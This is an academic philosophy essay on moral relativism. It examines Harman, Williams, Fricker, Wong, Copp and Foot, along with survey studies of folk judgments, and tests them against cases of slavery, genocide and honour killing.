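In 1978 Harman defended the link between duties and reasons by comparing morality with law. A legal demand applies to anyone in the territory who meets certain conditions, whether or not they have any reason to obey it. But Harman said a moral demand applies to people only if they accept it, or if they fail to accept it only because of ignorance, not thinking something through, or a defect such as confusion or mental illness. He was inclined to think that some professional criminals have no qualms about killing people for gain, even though they know the facts, reason well and have no such defect. If so, on his view the demand not to kill does not apply to them.

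Many people would say that this gets the difference backwards. You can escape a country's laws by leaving it, but you still have a duty not to murder even if you stop caring about it. Ortcutt's claim not to be killed also seems to depend on facts about Ortcutt, not on how his killer was brought up.

Tilley (2004), in *Justifying Reasons, Motivating Reasons, and Agent Relativism in Ethics*, breaks this kind of argument into three claims: moral requirements give people reasons to act, these reasons must be able to motivate them, and motivation comes from their interests or desires. Critics have attacked different parts of the argument.

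William Frankena thought the argument used "reason" in two senses. A motivating reason is a motive, while a justifying reason is a reason to think that someone ought to do something. The killer has no motive to spare Ortcutt, but there are excellent reasons to think that he ought to. Harman replied that nobody had given any evidence for this ambiguity, and that the definition of a justifying reason is circular. For Harman, to think that you ought to do something is to think that you have reasons to do it, so a justifying reason would be a reason to think that you have reasons. Tilley also thinks Frankena's charge fails. He says the argument can use "reason" throughout to mean a reason for a person to do something, which is broader than a motive he has and narrower than a reason to think he ought to do it.

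Kant denied the last of Tilley's three claims. If reason alone can motivate people, the killer may have a reason to spare Ortcutt just because the killer is rational, even though he laughs at that reason. Harman assumes without argument that Kant is wrong.

Philippa Foot, Ronald Milo and Peter Railton instead deny that moral requirements always give people reasons. This looks like the critic's best reply to Harman, because it concedes everything he says about the killer's psychology. The killer may have no desire that sparing Ortcutt would serve, and no amount of clear thinking would give him one, but it is still wrong of him to kill Ortcutt. The critic has to admit that the killer might agree it is wrong and ask why he should care, and she may have no answer that would move him. But she was trying to show that he is in the wrong, which she can do without showing that he is irrational.

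In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman describes discussions with his students that leave this reply out. He asks them to imagine Martians who are invulnerable, care nothing about human beings and have no reason at all not to harm them, and then asks whether it would be wrong of the Martians to harm people. Some students say no. Others say yes but take it back when he reminds them that the Martians have no reason to refrain. A third group insists that he can only have meant reasons of self-interest, because the Martians must have a moral reason. Harman thinks the students in this third group are not relativists, and he is inclined to think that only relativists could take their answer back.

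A student who agreed with Foot would say that the Martians have no reason to refrain but would still be wrong not to. Harman doesn't describe anyone who gives this answer. A student who takes back her "yes" might also be an objectivist whom Harman has persuaded, for the moment, that duties require reasons.

Parents often make inner judgments about children too young to care about them. They tell a three-year-old that it was wrong of him to hit his sister, hoping he will come to care. Harman says that in such cases the speaker may be pretending that the child is already sensitive to the relevant considerations. Some parents may be pretending, but most would say they meant it.

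### Evil, but not wrong of him

If Harman is right about reasons, is it a serious loss that we can call Hitler evil but can't say it was wrong of him to order the extermination of the Jews?

Harman lets us say that what Hitler did was wrong, but not that it was wrong of him to do it. Few people would notice the difference, but the second judgment implies that he had reason to act otherwise and that others could have demanded it of him. Without such judgments, much of what we can still say concerns defending ourselves. We can repel enemies, hunt criminals and pity their victims, but we could do nearly all of this if a man-eating tiger were on the loose. Ortcutt's widow would probably think that the killer had wronged her husband, which a tiger could not do.

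Harman's example of the cannibals shows the problem better than his example of Hitler. He would let us call the cannibals savages, but he refuses to say that they ought not to have eaten their prisoner. He wants to avoid holding them to a morality they don't share, but this is more insulting than telling them that they did wrong, because someone who says they ought to have spared the prisoner is treating them as people who could have listened.

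Harman also has to decide whether to say that it was *not* wrong of Hitler to do what he did. He regards a student who says that it would not be wrong of the Martians to harm people as giving the relativist answer. Saying the same about Hitler would be appalling, because "it wasn't wrong of him" normally means that he was permitted to do it. Harman might mean only that no moral demand applied to Hitler, just as none applies to a flood. That is less offensive, but the comparison is weak because Hitler, unlike a flood, made speeches defending his actions.

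Whether Hitler was beyond the reach of moral considerations is a factual question about his mind, and Harman infers the answer from what Hitler did. Those actions are weak evidence, since people often do things they have some reason not to do. The inference is weaker still for the many others who carried out his policy. In October 1943 Heinrich Himmler told SS officers at Posen that most of them knew what it was to see hundreds of corpses lying together, and that enduring this while remaining decent had made them hard. Men who felt nothing against mass murder would hardly have needed this kind of praise. If they had to overcome some reluctance, even on Harman's view they probably had a reason to refuse, and it was wrong of them not to.

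Harman's view gives a strange result if the running example has two brothers. One loved his sister and hesitated before killing her. The other had never cared about his sister and killed her without hesitating. The first brother had some reason to spare his sister, so the outsider may be able to say that he ought to have done so, but she can't say this about the second. Harman would reply that she can say much worse things about the second brother. But when we call someone callous, we don't normally take back the judgment that it was wrong of him to do what he did.

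Harman's later formulation loses some of the appeal of the 1975 version because it makes "what Hitler did was wrong" relative to a framework as well. He mentions that a relativist might introduce a way of speaking in which she assesses other people's moral claims by her own framework. The outsider could then call the brother's defence of the killing false. But this would make Harman's position much like appraiser relativism, and it would have the same difficulty explaining the brother's error.

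### Williams on societies too remote to judge

Harman applied his 1975 view to two imaginary societies with hereditary slavery. In one, everybody accepts slavery, including the slaves. Other parts of the society's moral understanding count against it, but a myth that slaves are subhuman hides the conflict. Harman thinks we can say that the owners there ought to free their slaves. In the other society, nothing in the moral understanding counts against slavery. He thinks we can say that this society is unjust and that slavery ought not to exist in it, but not that it was wrong of the owners to have slaves.

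Harman doubts that a society of the second kind is likely. It is arbitrary to treat people differently according to whether they were born slave or free, and people are under some pressure to make their attitudes coherent. But habit and self-interest may outweigh this pressure until the slaves organise and threaten to rebel, which gives the owners a new reason to reach an agreement with them. If the slaves are too weak to rebel, they have to hope that their owners dislike being arbitrary.

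Harman adds that inner judgments become less appropriate the more remote people are from us, even if their society's own principles condemn slavery, because it gets harder to see our moral understanding as a later stage of theirs. Remoteness is central to Williams's theory. According to *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), a lecture on his philosophy, Williams first argued for a "relativism of distance" in 1974, in "The Truth in Relativism", and hardly changed the argument in later discussions.

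Williams was interested in conflicts between whole ethical outlooks, large bodies of belief and attitude that nobody could live by at the same time. A group of people faces a real confrontation with another outlook if it is a real option for them, meaning they could come to live by it without losing their grip on reality or deceiving themselves. If they know about the outlook but couldn't live by it in this way, the confrontation is only notional. For example, nobody today can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, because the societies in which those lives made sense no longer exist.

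Williams held that in a notional confrontation, the question of whether the other outlook is right doesn't really arise. We can say that the samurai's outlook was wrong, but the judgment serves none of the purposes it would serve if we might adopt that outlook or had to live with people who held it. Unlike the vulgar relativist, Williams doesn't conclude that anyone has a duty to be tolerant.

Relativism of distance still allows people to condemn present-day atrocities. People can move between present-day societies, marry and take up the local way of life, so the confrontation between the societies' outlooks is real. Nazism was a real option for millions of people less than a century ago, and in *Interlude* Williams mentioned other societies' confrontation with Nazi Germany as a paradigm of conflict. The theory applies only to practices such as *tsujigiri* and ancient slavery, which were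 accepted by people who are long dead and whose way of life has gone.

*A Humanistic Discipline* describes the argument as "seriously compressed in the wrong place". The inference from "we could not live like that" to "we cannot assess it" certainly needs more support. Lomasky's point about the gangster applies here too. It would be pointless to condemn a samurai who has been dead for centuries, but the judgment could still be true. Whether he wronged the passer-by he cut in half doesn't seem to depend on whether anyone alive today could become a samurai.

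Williams's focus on whole outlooks also creates a difficulty about particular practices. Nobody can now adopt the outlook of an ancient Athenian, but Americans owned slaves until the 1860s, and people still hold others in forced labour. If we can say that an American slaveholder did wrong when he sold a child away from her mother, it is hard to see why we can't say the same about an Athenian who did it. Williams could answer that a practice means something different inside a different outlook. This is plausible for piety or honour, but much less so for the sale of the child, since her mother's grief doesn't depend on the rest of the owner's beliefs. Williams also thought that judgments about justice might be an exception to the relativism of distance, and people mostly want to say that ancient slavery was unjust.

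### Fricker on blame, and the ancient slaveholder

Fricker responded to Williams in "The Relativism of Blame and Williams's Relativism of Distance" (2010). She thinks we can still say that a practice in the distant past was wrong, but that it may no longer be appropriate to blame the people who took part if they could not have known better. An Athenian who owned slaves was doing wrong, but if nobody in his position could have been expected to see this, it would be unfair to blame him.

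Objectivists can accept Fricker's view without becoming relativists about wrongness. They already excuse a doctor who gave the best treatment known in her time, even though it harmed her patients. The objection about atrocities has little force against Fricker's view, since she never says that slavery was permissible or that outsiders should keep quiet about it.

Fricker also differs from Harman about whom to exempt from moral judgment. The employee of Murder, Incorporated knows what other people think about murder and doesn't care. Harman exempts him from the judgment that he ought not to kill, but he can't plead ignorance. The opposite is true of a slaveholder who would have freed his slaves at once if it had ever occurred to him that slavery was wrong. He had the concern that Harman requires, so it may well have been wrong of him to keep them, but Fricker would have some reason not to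 blame him.

This leaves the question of who could not have known better. Aristotle reports in the *Politics* that some people thought slavery was contrary to nature, and unjust because it rested on force, so educated Athenians could have heard the case against it. Aristotle replied that some people are slaves by nature, but he admitted that men captured in war might be enslaved without being natural slaves. His own argument therefore implied that some owners had no right to the people they owned, but he did not conclude that slavery should be abolished.

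Greek slave owners' failure to question slavery looks like what Moody-Adams calls affected ignorance. She rejects the idea that growing up in a slave society made people unable to see that slavery was wrong. Greeks knew what it was like to become a slave, because it could happen to them if they lost a war, and owners could also have asked their slaves. If an owner avoided asking whether he was entitled to enslave someone else, he can't use his failure to think about it as an excuse.

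She may underestimate how hard it was to imagine an alternative. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), Williams argued that most Greeks didn't regard slavery as just. They thought it was necessary, so they had little use for the question of whether it was just. They could see that becoming a slave was a terrible misfortune without thinking that a city could manage without slaves. This is a better excuse than not having noticed that slaves suffer, but it is limited. A man who honestly believed that Athens needed slaves did not have to believe that he needed to beat his. It may be inappropriate to blame him for owning slaves but still appropriate to blame him for how he treated them.

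The brother has a much weaker excuse. He lives alongside the woman who opposes the custom, and he may have heard her arguments. A boy of fourteen who approves of such killings because his parents do is easier to excuse than a grown man who has heard the objections and kills his sister anyway.

A relativist who wants to use Fricker's excuse has to explain what the slaveholder did not know. If his own society's principles condemned slavery, he did not know what they implied. But the owners in Harman's second slave society lived by principles that permitted slavery, and they may have understood those principles perfectly well, in which case they had overlooked nothing by their own code. An appraiser relativist can say that they failed to see that slavery was wrong, if she means wrong by her code. But she would then be excusing them for not knowing something that was false by their own standards.

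## What experiments show about judging acts in other cultures

The objection about atrocities depends on intuitions that philosophers usually take for granted. Someone who uses the permission argument expects nearly everyone to agree that slavery was wrong even in societies that accepted it. The symmetry charge depends on the stronger claim that people who approved of slavery were mistaken, and not just by our code. Harman also relied on an intuition when he claimed that "it was wrong of Hitler" sounds odd. Over roughly the last twenty years, psychologists and philosophers have asked thousands of people about cases like these, though most respondents were students or volunteers on survey websites.

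### Slavery and whipping in other times

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, surveyed 1,635 adults online, most of them in the United States. Each participant read two short descriptions and after each one said whether the behaviour was OK and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9. One pair described slavery in ancient Greece and Rome and slavery in the American South 200 years ago. Of the people who read it, 11% said ancient slavery was OK and 7% said American slavery was.

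Kelly and colleagues call this difference dramatic and think it confirms the "Williams-Harman conjecture", their name for the idea that people don't extend some moral rules to other cultures or periods. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.021), but an average of about 180 people read each pair, so it amounts to perhaps seven people. More strikingly, about nine in ten rejected ancient slavery, even though the description presented it as an important part of the economic and social system. This supports the permission argument about as strongly as a survey could.

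People were much more willing to excuse whipping. Participants were told that almost everyone 300 years ago thought whipping appropriate. Many said that an officer who gave a drunken sailor five lashes at that time did nothing wrong, but that an officer who did the same in 2004 acted wrongly. In other pairs, Kelly and colleagues changed only whether the authorities had prohibited the act. Without a prohibition, 44% accepted a teacher spanking a pupil and 58% accepted the physical abuse of commandos in training. The figures fell to 5% and 9% when the authorities had prohibited these acts.

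These answers don't necessarily reflect relativism. A sergeant who abuses trainees after the Pentagon has forbidden it is also disobeying orders, and his trainees may not have expected such treatment when they volunteered, so a participant could apply one principle to both cases and still answer differently. In most scenarios, the answers also depended on which description people read first, and Kelly and colleagues say it isn't clear how to interpret this.

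The survey doesn't test Harman's claim about odd-sounding judgments either. Someone who answers that ancient slavery was not OK may mean only that it was unjust, which Harman allows us to say. A better test would be to ask people how natural it sounds to say "it was wrong of him" about Hitler and about the umbrella thief.

### Changing only what the agent's society accepts

*The moral universalism-relativism debate* (Quintelier, De Smet and Fessler, 2013) tried to vary the agent's moral code while keeping everything else the same. It describes two fictional modern cargo ships with American crews, sailing under a foreign flag whose law allows officers to whip sailors or deprive them of food. On one ship everybody thinks whipping is an appropriate punishment and nobody approves of food deprivation, while on the other these views are reversed. On each ship an officer gives a drunken sailor five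 lashes.

In one experiment, 991 people, nearly half of them American and 40% Indian, judged a whipping on two ships. Of these, 46% said it was morally permissible on the ship where nobody approved of it, and 61% said so about the ship where everybody did. But most people gave the same answer about both ships. Only 17% judged as an agent relativist would, that the whipping was wrong on the first ship and permissible on the second.

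A second experiment, with 653 people in the United States, included a story much closer to an atrocity. Horace and Symetor are extraterrestrials from different planets, and each kills his youngest child for being ugly. Horace's people believe that murder is wrong, while Symetor's people prize beauty, care nothing about life and believe that murder is permissible. In another story, two men from different countries put their elderly parents in an expensive, high-quality home. People in one country believe that a good son does this, while people in the other believe that a good son looks after his parents himself.

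| Story | Accepted the act when the agent's people reject it | Accepted the act when the agent's people approve of it | Changed from rejecting to accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whipping a sailor | 23% | 43% | 21% |
| Killing an ugly child | 8% | 26% | 21% |
| Putting parents in a home (said he did his duty) | 24% | 84% | 62% |

Most people evidently think that what you owe your parents depends on where you live, but 71% said both child-killings were wrong. The answers about parents are also easy to explain without relativism. A mother may feel abandoned in a care home if she expected to live with her son, but not if she expected to move to one. The single principle that children should respect their parents' expectations would therefore give different results in the two countries.

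The 21% who accepted only Symetor's killing are more of a problem for the critic, because they seem to judge an atrocity the way agent relativists do. But Symetor and his child both belong to a species that cares nothing about life, so some of these participants may have assumed that the child didn't mind dying. People might be less willing to assume that about the daughter in A.

### Whether the person who approves must be mistaken

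How people judge someone who approves of the killing matters to the symmetry charge. Early studies suggested that they think he is mistaken. In 2004 the philosopher Shaun Nichols told participants about one man who says it's okay to hit people just because you feel like it and another who denies it. About 78% said that one man was right and the other wrong, rather than that there was no fact of the matter. Cecilia Wainryb and her colleagues presented a similar disagreement to children, and every five- and seven-year-old said that only one side could be right, as did 94% of the nine-year-olds.

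In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) compared how objective people consider moral claims and other kinds of claims. In their first experiment, 50 Princeton students rated 26 statements, such as that Boston is further north than Los Angeles, that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad, and that Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton. They also said whether each was true, false or an opinion. The experimenter then chose statements on which the student had a strong view and said that someone disagreed. Students could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, or that perhaps neither of them was. On average, they treated moral statements as clearly more objective than statements about taste or convention and almost as objective as scientific facts, though this varied a good deal between students and between moral issues.

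According to a review by the philosopher James Beebe, Goodwin and Darley found in later work that people treat condemnations of wrongdoing as more objective than praise of good deeds. People also treat a moral claim as more objective if they believe that most others accept it. We would therefore expect people to treat condemnations of slavery and genocide as especially objective.

In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues suspected that earlier participants had answered this way because they imagined two people from the same culture. Americans asked whether January is a winter month will probably say that anyone who denies it is wrong, until you mention Australia. So the researchers varied who was disagreeing. They told 223 students at Baruch College in New York that a man named Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive, and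 that Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a random passer-by, much as the samurai did with his sword. A classmate thinks these acts are wrong. The person who thinks they are permissible is another student, a member of an Amazonian warrior tribe called the Mamilons, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. The average rating was 5.4 when both were students, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. A similar but much weaker pattern appeared among 151 students in Singapore. The pattern also held when 61 students in South Carolina answered all three versions side by side, so people don't seem to see the change in their answers as a mistake.

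Sarkissian and colleagues conclude that people move towards relativism as they consider more distant ways of life. But the average answer about the Mamilon was slightly above the midpoint, so on the whole these students still leaned towards saying that somebody must be wrong. The average for these killings fell below the midpoint only for the pentagon enthusiast. The researchers never asked whether Horace did wrong, so a student could think his act monstrous while giving the most relativist answer available and agreeing with every premise of the permission argument.

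Two further experiments, with students at Duke University, make the result harder to dismiss. Students were far more willing to say that a Mamilon might not be wrong when he approved of robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday (3.3) than when he believed that pasta grows on trees or that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter (5.5). The last experiment tested whether "wrong" might mean "unreasonable, given what he knows". On the moral questions, students tended to reject the claim that one of the two beliefs must be incorrect (2.9), but leaned slightly towards agreeing that one of the two people must lack a good reason for his belief (4.4). So even students who wouldn't call the Mamilon's opinion false may have thought it was flawed.

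### What people mean when they say that both could be right

Someone who denies that at least one of two people who disagree must be wrong might be a relativist, or an expressivist who thinks that neither opinion can be true or false. But a truth relativist should agree that one of them is wrong, so the researchers would count her as an objectivist. At best, this question identifies contextualists.

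People may also be imagining different facts. Quintelier (2011), in *The bridges between 'is' and 'ought'*, points out that students might have supposed that the tribe had to kill some of its children to avoid famine, or that the extraterrestrial was badly informed about what happened. A student who excuses the Pentar for one of these reasons isn't being a relativist. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, later varied whether the alien could understand the harmful action and found high rates of objectivism. Some of the apparent relativism about extraterrestrials may therefore have been doubt about whether they knew what they were approving of.

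The child-killing experiment by Quintelier and colleagues provides more evidence that people misread such questions. The researchers asked whether each killing was permissible. They also had an alien from the other planet say that it was, and asked whether the alien's statement was true. Most philosophers consider these the same question. Yet of the 178 people who said that neither killing was permissible, 104 said that at least one alien's statement was true.

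Contextualism could explain some of these answers. If "permissible" means "permitted by our code" when one of Symetor's people says it, then his statement about Horace is true, and a participant can consistently add that the killing was wrong by her own code. This fits the answers of 43 of the 104. The other 61 accepted the statement about Symetor's killing, although the speaker came from Horace's planet, where people believe that murder is wrong. They may have taken him to be reporting what Symetor's people allow, which an anthropologist could do without approving of it. Quintelier and colleagues think that confusion alone can't explain the relativism they found, because people who gave relativist answers to one question tended to give them to the other. This argument is fairly convincing for whipping and for duties to parents, but much less so for the child-killing.

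Asking people directly for their views on morality isn't obviously better. One widely used questionnaire, Donelson Forsyth's Ethics Position Questionnaire, measures relativism partly by whether people agree that what is ethical varies between situations and societies. Quintelier notes that they could agree with this only as a description of what different societies believe. Lance Bush and David Moss argued in 2020 that most people don't interpret questions about the status of morality as researchers intend. This seems plausible, since philosophers took a long time to separate the possible meanings.

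### Relativist answers and tolerance

People might also avoid saying that a Mamilon "must be wrong" because it sounds intolerant. Moss et al. (2025) found that people regard relativists as more tolerant, more empathic and of better moral character than objectivists. In another study in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, participants changed their answers when asked to give the ones that would most impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them. But simply telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no effect. So people know which answer makes a good impression, but it isn't clear that this influences what they say in an ordinary survey.

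Williams showed that relativism doesn't justify tolerance, but relativists could still be more tolerant in practice. Beebe reports that Goodwin and Darley found objectivists to be less comfortable with moral disagreement. Joshua Knobe, one of Sarkissian's co-authors, says in the National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) that people seem to become more relativist as they engage with other perspectives, and he mentions a link between relativism and the trait of openness to experience. Open-minded people might therefore be both more relativist and more tolerant without either attitude causing the other.

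Being comfortable with someone who disagrees with you is also very different from standing by while he kills his sister. Some relativists also have a motive to be intolerant of people who intervene. Quintelier describes an agent relativist who thinks whipping is permissible in a culture that accepts it, and who would therefore try to stop outsiders from interfering.

### How much the critic can take from the surveys

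Surveys cannot settle whether relativism is true. But a contextualist who claims to describe what people mean by "wrong" has to explain how they use the word, and a critic who appeals to what "we" are certain of should care how many people agree with her.

The objector can say with some confidence that most people condemn atrocities even when the agent's society accepts them, which is all she needs against agent relativism. There is less support for the further claim that most people think those who approve of the atrocities are mistaken, regardless of anyone's moral code. The best evidence for it comes from disagreements between people who seem to share a culture, where a relativist would also expect one of them to be wrong. None of these researchers asked whether participants were surer of this claim than of the premises for relativism, a comparison the argument modelled on Moore requires.

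A relativist can also use Goodwin and Darley's finding about consensus. If people treat a moral claim as more objective because they think everyone around them accepts it, they may be certain that slavery is wrong partly because they have never met anyone who defends it. An objectivist can answer that agreement is often a sign that people have discovered something, as it is in science. But in a slave society, the same tendency would presumably have made slaveholders just as sure that slavery was objectively permissible.

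## Limits on which moralities can be valid

Some relativists deny that a slave society's approval of slavery, however sincere and certain, is enough to make slavery right there. They think that more than one moral code is valid, but that a code must meet certain conditions, called adequacy constraints, to be valid for anyone. A society's acceptance of a code matters only if the code meets them. Wong (2018), in *Relativism and pluralism in moral epistemology*, defends a "modest" relativism of this kind against the extreme view that any morality is as justified as any other.

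An adequacy constraint that excluded A's custom would help the relativist even if everyone in A approved of the killings, knew the facts and had consistent standards. The relativist wouldn't need to find anything in A's code that condemned the brother, because the code would be invalid on this point. The woman in A would be right from the start, even if she never persuaded anyone, and so would the first abolitionist in a slave society. The relativist could also reject the symmetry charge's premise that neither code is correct in any further sense.

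But the relativist has to say where the constraints come from. If she adds "and no genocide" to her theory, she hasn't explained why genocide is wrong where people accept it. David Wong, David Copp and Philippa Foot each try to derive constraints from something less controversial.

### Wong: what a morality has to achieve

Wong starts from what moralities are for. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Natural Moralities*, a review of the book he published under that title in 2006, his argument runs roughly as follows:

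1. The function of morality is to promote social cooperation and individual flourishing.
2. Human nature and the circumstances of human life limit which codes can do this.
3. So a code that can't do it is not a true morality, even if a society accepts it.
4. But more than one code can do it.
5. Among those codes, the norms that a group accepts determine which moral statements by its members are true.

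Wong's clearest example of a limit is reciprocity, which he proposed in 1996. People are by nature altruistic but also deeply selfish, so a code that relied on pure altruism would not keep them cooperating. Every adequate morality must therefore require people to return good for good in some fitting way. By 2006 he also required a morality to support "effective agency", the abilities people need to set priorities among their goals and act on them with a reasonable chance of success. Children get these abilities largely from the people who raise them, so an adequate morality must foster personal relationships such as those in a family.

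In his 2023 book, Wong describes morality's two functions as promoting cooperation between people and coherence among each person's motives. Coherence may be easier to achieve than flourishing. A slave who had learned to want only what her owner wanted could have coherent motives.

These limits are only as secure as the claims about human nature behind them. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article points out that Mahayana Buddhists believe everyone can overcome self-interest completely. If they are right, a morality without reciprocity might work.

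Wong argues for the other half of his view, that there is more than one true morality, by appealing to what he calls moral ambivalence. This is the experience of disagreeing with someone, seeing that she is still reasonable, and becoming less confident that you alone are right. It typically happens when two people share values, such as individual rights and social utility, but rank them differently. Hardly anyone feels this way about the slave trade, so moral ambivalence gives no reason to be a relativist about slavery. Wong can therefore limit relativism without weakening his main argument for it.

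Wong also avoids one of Harman's problems. He accepts that a particular person may not be rationally required to care about moral reasons, and says only that human beings in general must be capable of caring about them. He can therefore say that the employee of Murder, Incorporated ought not to kill Ortcutt, even if nothing would move this man to spare him.

### Copp: which code a society has reason to choose

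David Copp proposed a different test in *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an act can be wrong only relative to some society's justified moral code. A code is justified only if rationality would require the society to choose it. That choice depends partly on the society's non-moral values, which differ between societies, so an act may be wrong for one society and not for another.

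But Copp thinks that a society's basic needs matter more than its other values, and that all societies have the same basic needs. Every society needs to maintain its population and its system of cooperation from one generation to the next. Copp also thinks that any justified code would have to help people meet their own basic needs, including physical survival, self-respect and friendship, because people can't be even minimally rational agents without them.

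On this theory, the code that people in A accept may be quite different from the one A has most reason to choose. They may value family honour very highly, but that value affects which code A has most reason to choose only where A's basic needs leave the choice open.

Copp describes the needs of societies so generally that it is easy to believe all societies share them, but it is harder to believe that these needs nearly always outweigh everything else. A person can rationally risk her life for something she values more than safety. Similarly, a society of warriors might prefer a glorious century to a long, uneventful history, and Copp would have to call this preference irrational.

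### Foot: what counts as a morality, and what counts as a good life

Markovits's *Summary* (2015) of Philippa Foot's essay on relativism explains one of her arguments by comparing moral concepts with concepts of taste. Foot thinks we could understand a society that considered good-looking exactly the faces we don't, but not one that did the same with "pretty". There is a limit to how differently people can apply the word "pretty" and still mean what we mean by it. Foot thinks the same is true of "right" and "ought".

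Her other examples are deliberately silly. A rule that we must walk round trees anticlockwise couldn't be anyone's fundamental moral principle. In *Depicting Human Form*, Mac Cumhaill mentions another, a prohibition on looking at hedgehogs by moonlight. Such rules aren't moral principles because they have no connection with benefit or harm.

Foot applied the argument to Hitler. As Markovits reports, Foot thought that people who saw no need to justify killing millions of innocents would not be using moral concepts at all. This excludes less than it seems to. In his speech at Posen, Himmler claimed that the Germans had a moral right, and a duty to their people, to destroy a people who had wanted to destroy them, so he evidently thought the killing needed a justification. His justification relied on a lie, but it was about benefit and harm. If someone really did see no need for a justification,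 Foot's argument would imply that he was not talking about right and wrong at all, whereas the critic wanted to say that he was mistaken about them.

Foot's other argument is more useful here. She held that human nature limits what a good human life could be, and that some moral judgments are therefore objectively true, including that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she compared human beings with other living things. A deer that can't run swiftly is defective as a deer, and human beings need the virtues as bees need stings. On this view, Himmler was defective as a human being, whatever his society accepted.

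Foot's argument is more direct than asking whether a code served German society, but she has to show that mercilessness to outsiders is a defect in people. Her comparison with deer and bees doesn't show this. Bees use their stings against outsiders, and people who are loyal and kind to one another and merciless to everyone else may live long, healthy and sociable lives.

Martha Nussbaum defended a related view in 1993. She argued that all human beings must deal with fear, bodily appetite and the distribution of resources, and that each of these has a corresponding virtue, such as courage, moderation or justice. She allows that a virtue may have more than one correct conception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that relativists may think her argument establishes rather little, since people have responded to bodily appetites with everything from asceticism to hedonism. Her view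 rules out atrocities only if every correct conception of justice protects strangers as well as one's own people.

### Slavery, genocide and honour killing

Wong's and Copp's constraints can exclude all three practices, but only if certain facts hold.

| Practice | What excludes it on Wong's theory | What excludes it on Copp's theory | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | Reciprocity and effective agency | People's need for self-respect, and often for survival | Slaves are among the people whose needs and flourishing count |
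| Genocide | Cooperation with the victims, and their flourishing | People's need for survival, and the society's need to maintain its population | The victims belong to the society |
| Honour killing | Effective agency, and the family relationships that support it | People's need for survival | Cooperation doesn't depend on the killings, and the code has to serve every member |

According to The Philosopher, slaves did most of the work in ancient agriculture, mining and construction, while Greek and Roman law allowed their owners to beat them, kill them or work them to death. This looks like a clear failure of reciprocity. An owner might reply that he gave his slaves food and shelter. Wong requires only that the return be proportional on some basis, so societies can differ about what is fitting, but working someone to death hardly counts as a return for her labour.

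Slavery also denied most slaves effective agency, though to different degrees. Pasion, who began as a slave of two Athenian bankers, gained his freedom and took over the bank. Wong's constraint therefore counts more clearly against the way most owners treated their slaves than against ownership itself. Copp's appeal to self-respect is a stronger objection to ownership itself, because it is hard for people to respect themselves if someone else can sell them, though some slaves no doubt managed it.

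The needs of the society as a whole don't exclude slavery. Athens and Rome kept slaves for centuries while maintaining both their population and their system of cooperation. They didn't need their slaves to live long or have children, because they could get more through war, slave raids and collecting abandoned children. If Copp's theory excludes slavery, it does so because a justified code must promote the needs of slaves as well as their owners.

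About 100,000 Jews served in the German army in the First World War. If reciprocity requires anything, it forbids a country to murder the people who fought for it. The Nazi genocide also destroyed part of the population that, on Copp's theory, German society needed to maintain. The Nazis had stripped German Jews of their citizenship in 1935, but this shouldn't change the result, because Wong and Copp can say that people belong to a society because they live and work in it, even if they aren't legally citizens.

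But fewer than 200,000 of the roughly six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust came from Germany. Most lived in Poland and the Soviet Union and had never belonged to German society. The explanation that genocide is wrong because a society is destroying its own members therefore leaves out nearly all the victims.

**Honour killing.** The daughter plainly belongs to A, so the doubtful assumption is the one about cooperation. The elders in A might say that arranged marriages keep the peace between families, and that without the threat of death daughters would break the arrangements and start feuds that killed many more people. If the elders were right, the need for cooperation would count in favour of the custom. But most societies keep the peace without killing daughters, and a family in A that felt wronged could accept compensation in money or cattle. Copp compares a code with its alternatives,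 and A would hardly be rationally required to choose killing if compensation would work as well.

It is less clear that A would have to choose a code that forbids the killings. If the killings are rare, A's code could promote survival very well in general, through peace and good medicine, while permitting a few families each year to kill a daughter. The relativist can reply that the killings frighten many more women than they kill, and so seriously damage women's agency throughout A. This reply is good in most real cases, but it works less well in the version of A where the women accept the custom and few feel threatened.

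She could also say that a code must promote the needs of each person, not only of people in general. That would rule out honour killing, however rare. But a society can survive and cooperate while sacrificing a few of its members, so she needs some other reason why each person's needs must count.

### Victims outside the society

In ancient Sparta, a subject people called the helots farmed the land for the citizens. According to Plutarch, who cites Aristotle, Spartan officials declared war on the helots every year so that a citizen could kill one without religious guilt. The Spartans lived off the helots' labour, so Wong could at least say that they owed the helots something in return. A case in which the killers did not depend on their victims at all would be harder for him.

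Suppose a small people live in the hills beyond A. They have never traded with A or fought it, and they are too weak to defend themselves. The people of A want the hill people's land, so they kill them all. The killers have no false beliefs about the hill people, such as that they are subhuman or dangerous. Among themselves, the people of A are honest and generous, and their children grow up secure.

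Killing the hill people does not harm cooperation within A, and A's members flourish. Reciprocity gives A no obligations to the hill people, because they have never done anything for A. Under Copp's test, A might even be rationally required to choose a code that permitted the killing if it were short of land, because the killing would help to maintain its population.

Foot's early work seems to have a similar gap. Mac Cumhaill quotes a 1972 footnote in which Foot says that morality's connection with harm makes it objectionable to kill human beings, but that we have "a genuine choice" about whether to count the unborn as human beings with human rights. In *Morality and Art*, Barnard (2008) says that murder is clearly objectionable but asks what counts as murder. Nothing suggests that Foot would have allowed A the same choice about the hill people. But people in A could admit that the hill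 people are human and still deny them the rights they give one another.

People who slaughter strangers may sometimes become cruel at home too, but many conquering peoples have gone on cooperating with one another for centuries, so the relativist can't assume that such a society would collapse. The effect at home is also the wrong reason to condemn the massacre. Kant thought people should not be cruel to animals because it would make them cruel to other people. If the relativist condemns the massacre because of what it does to the character of people in A, she treats the hill people as Kant treated animals.

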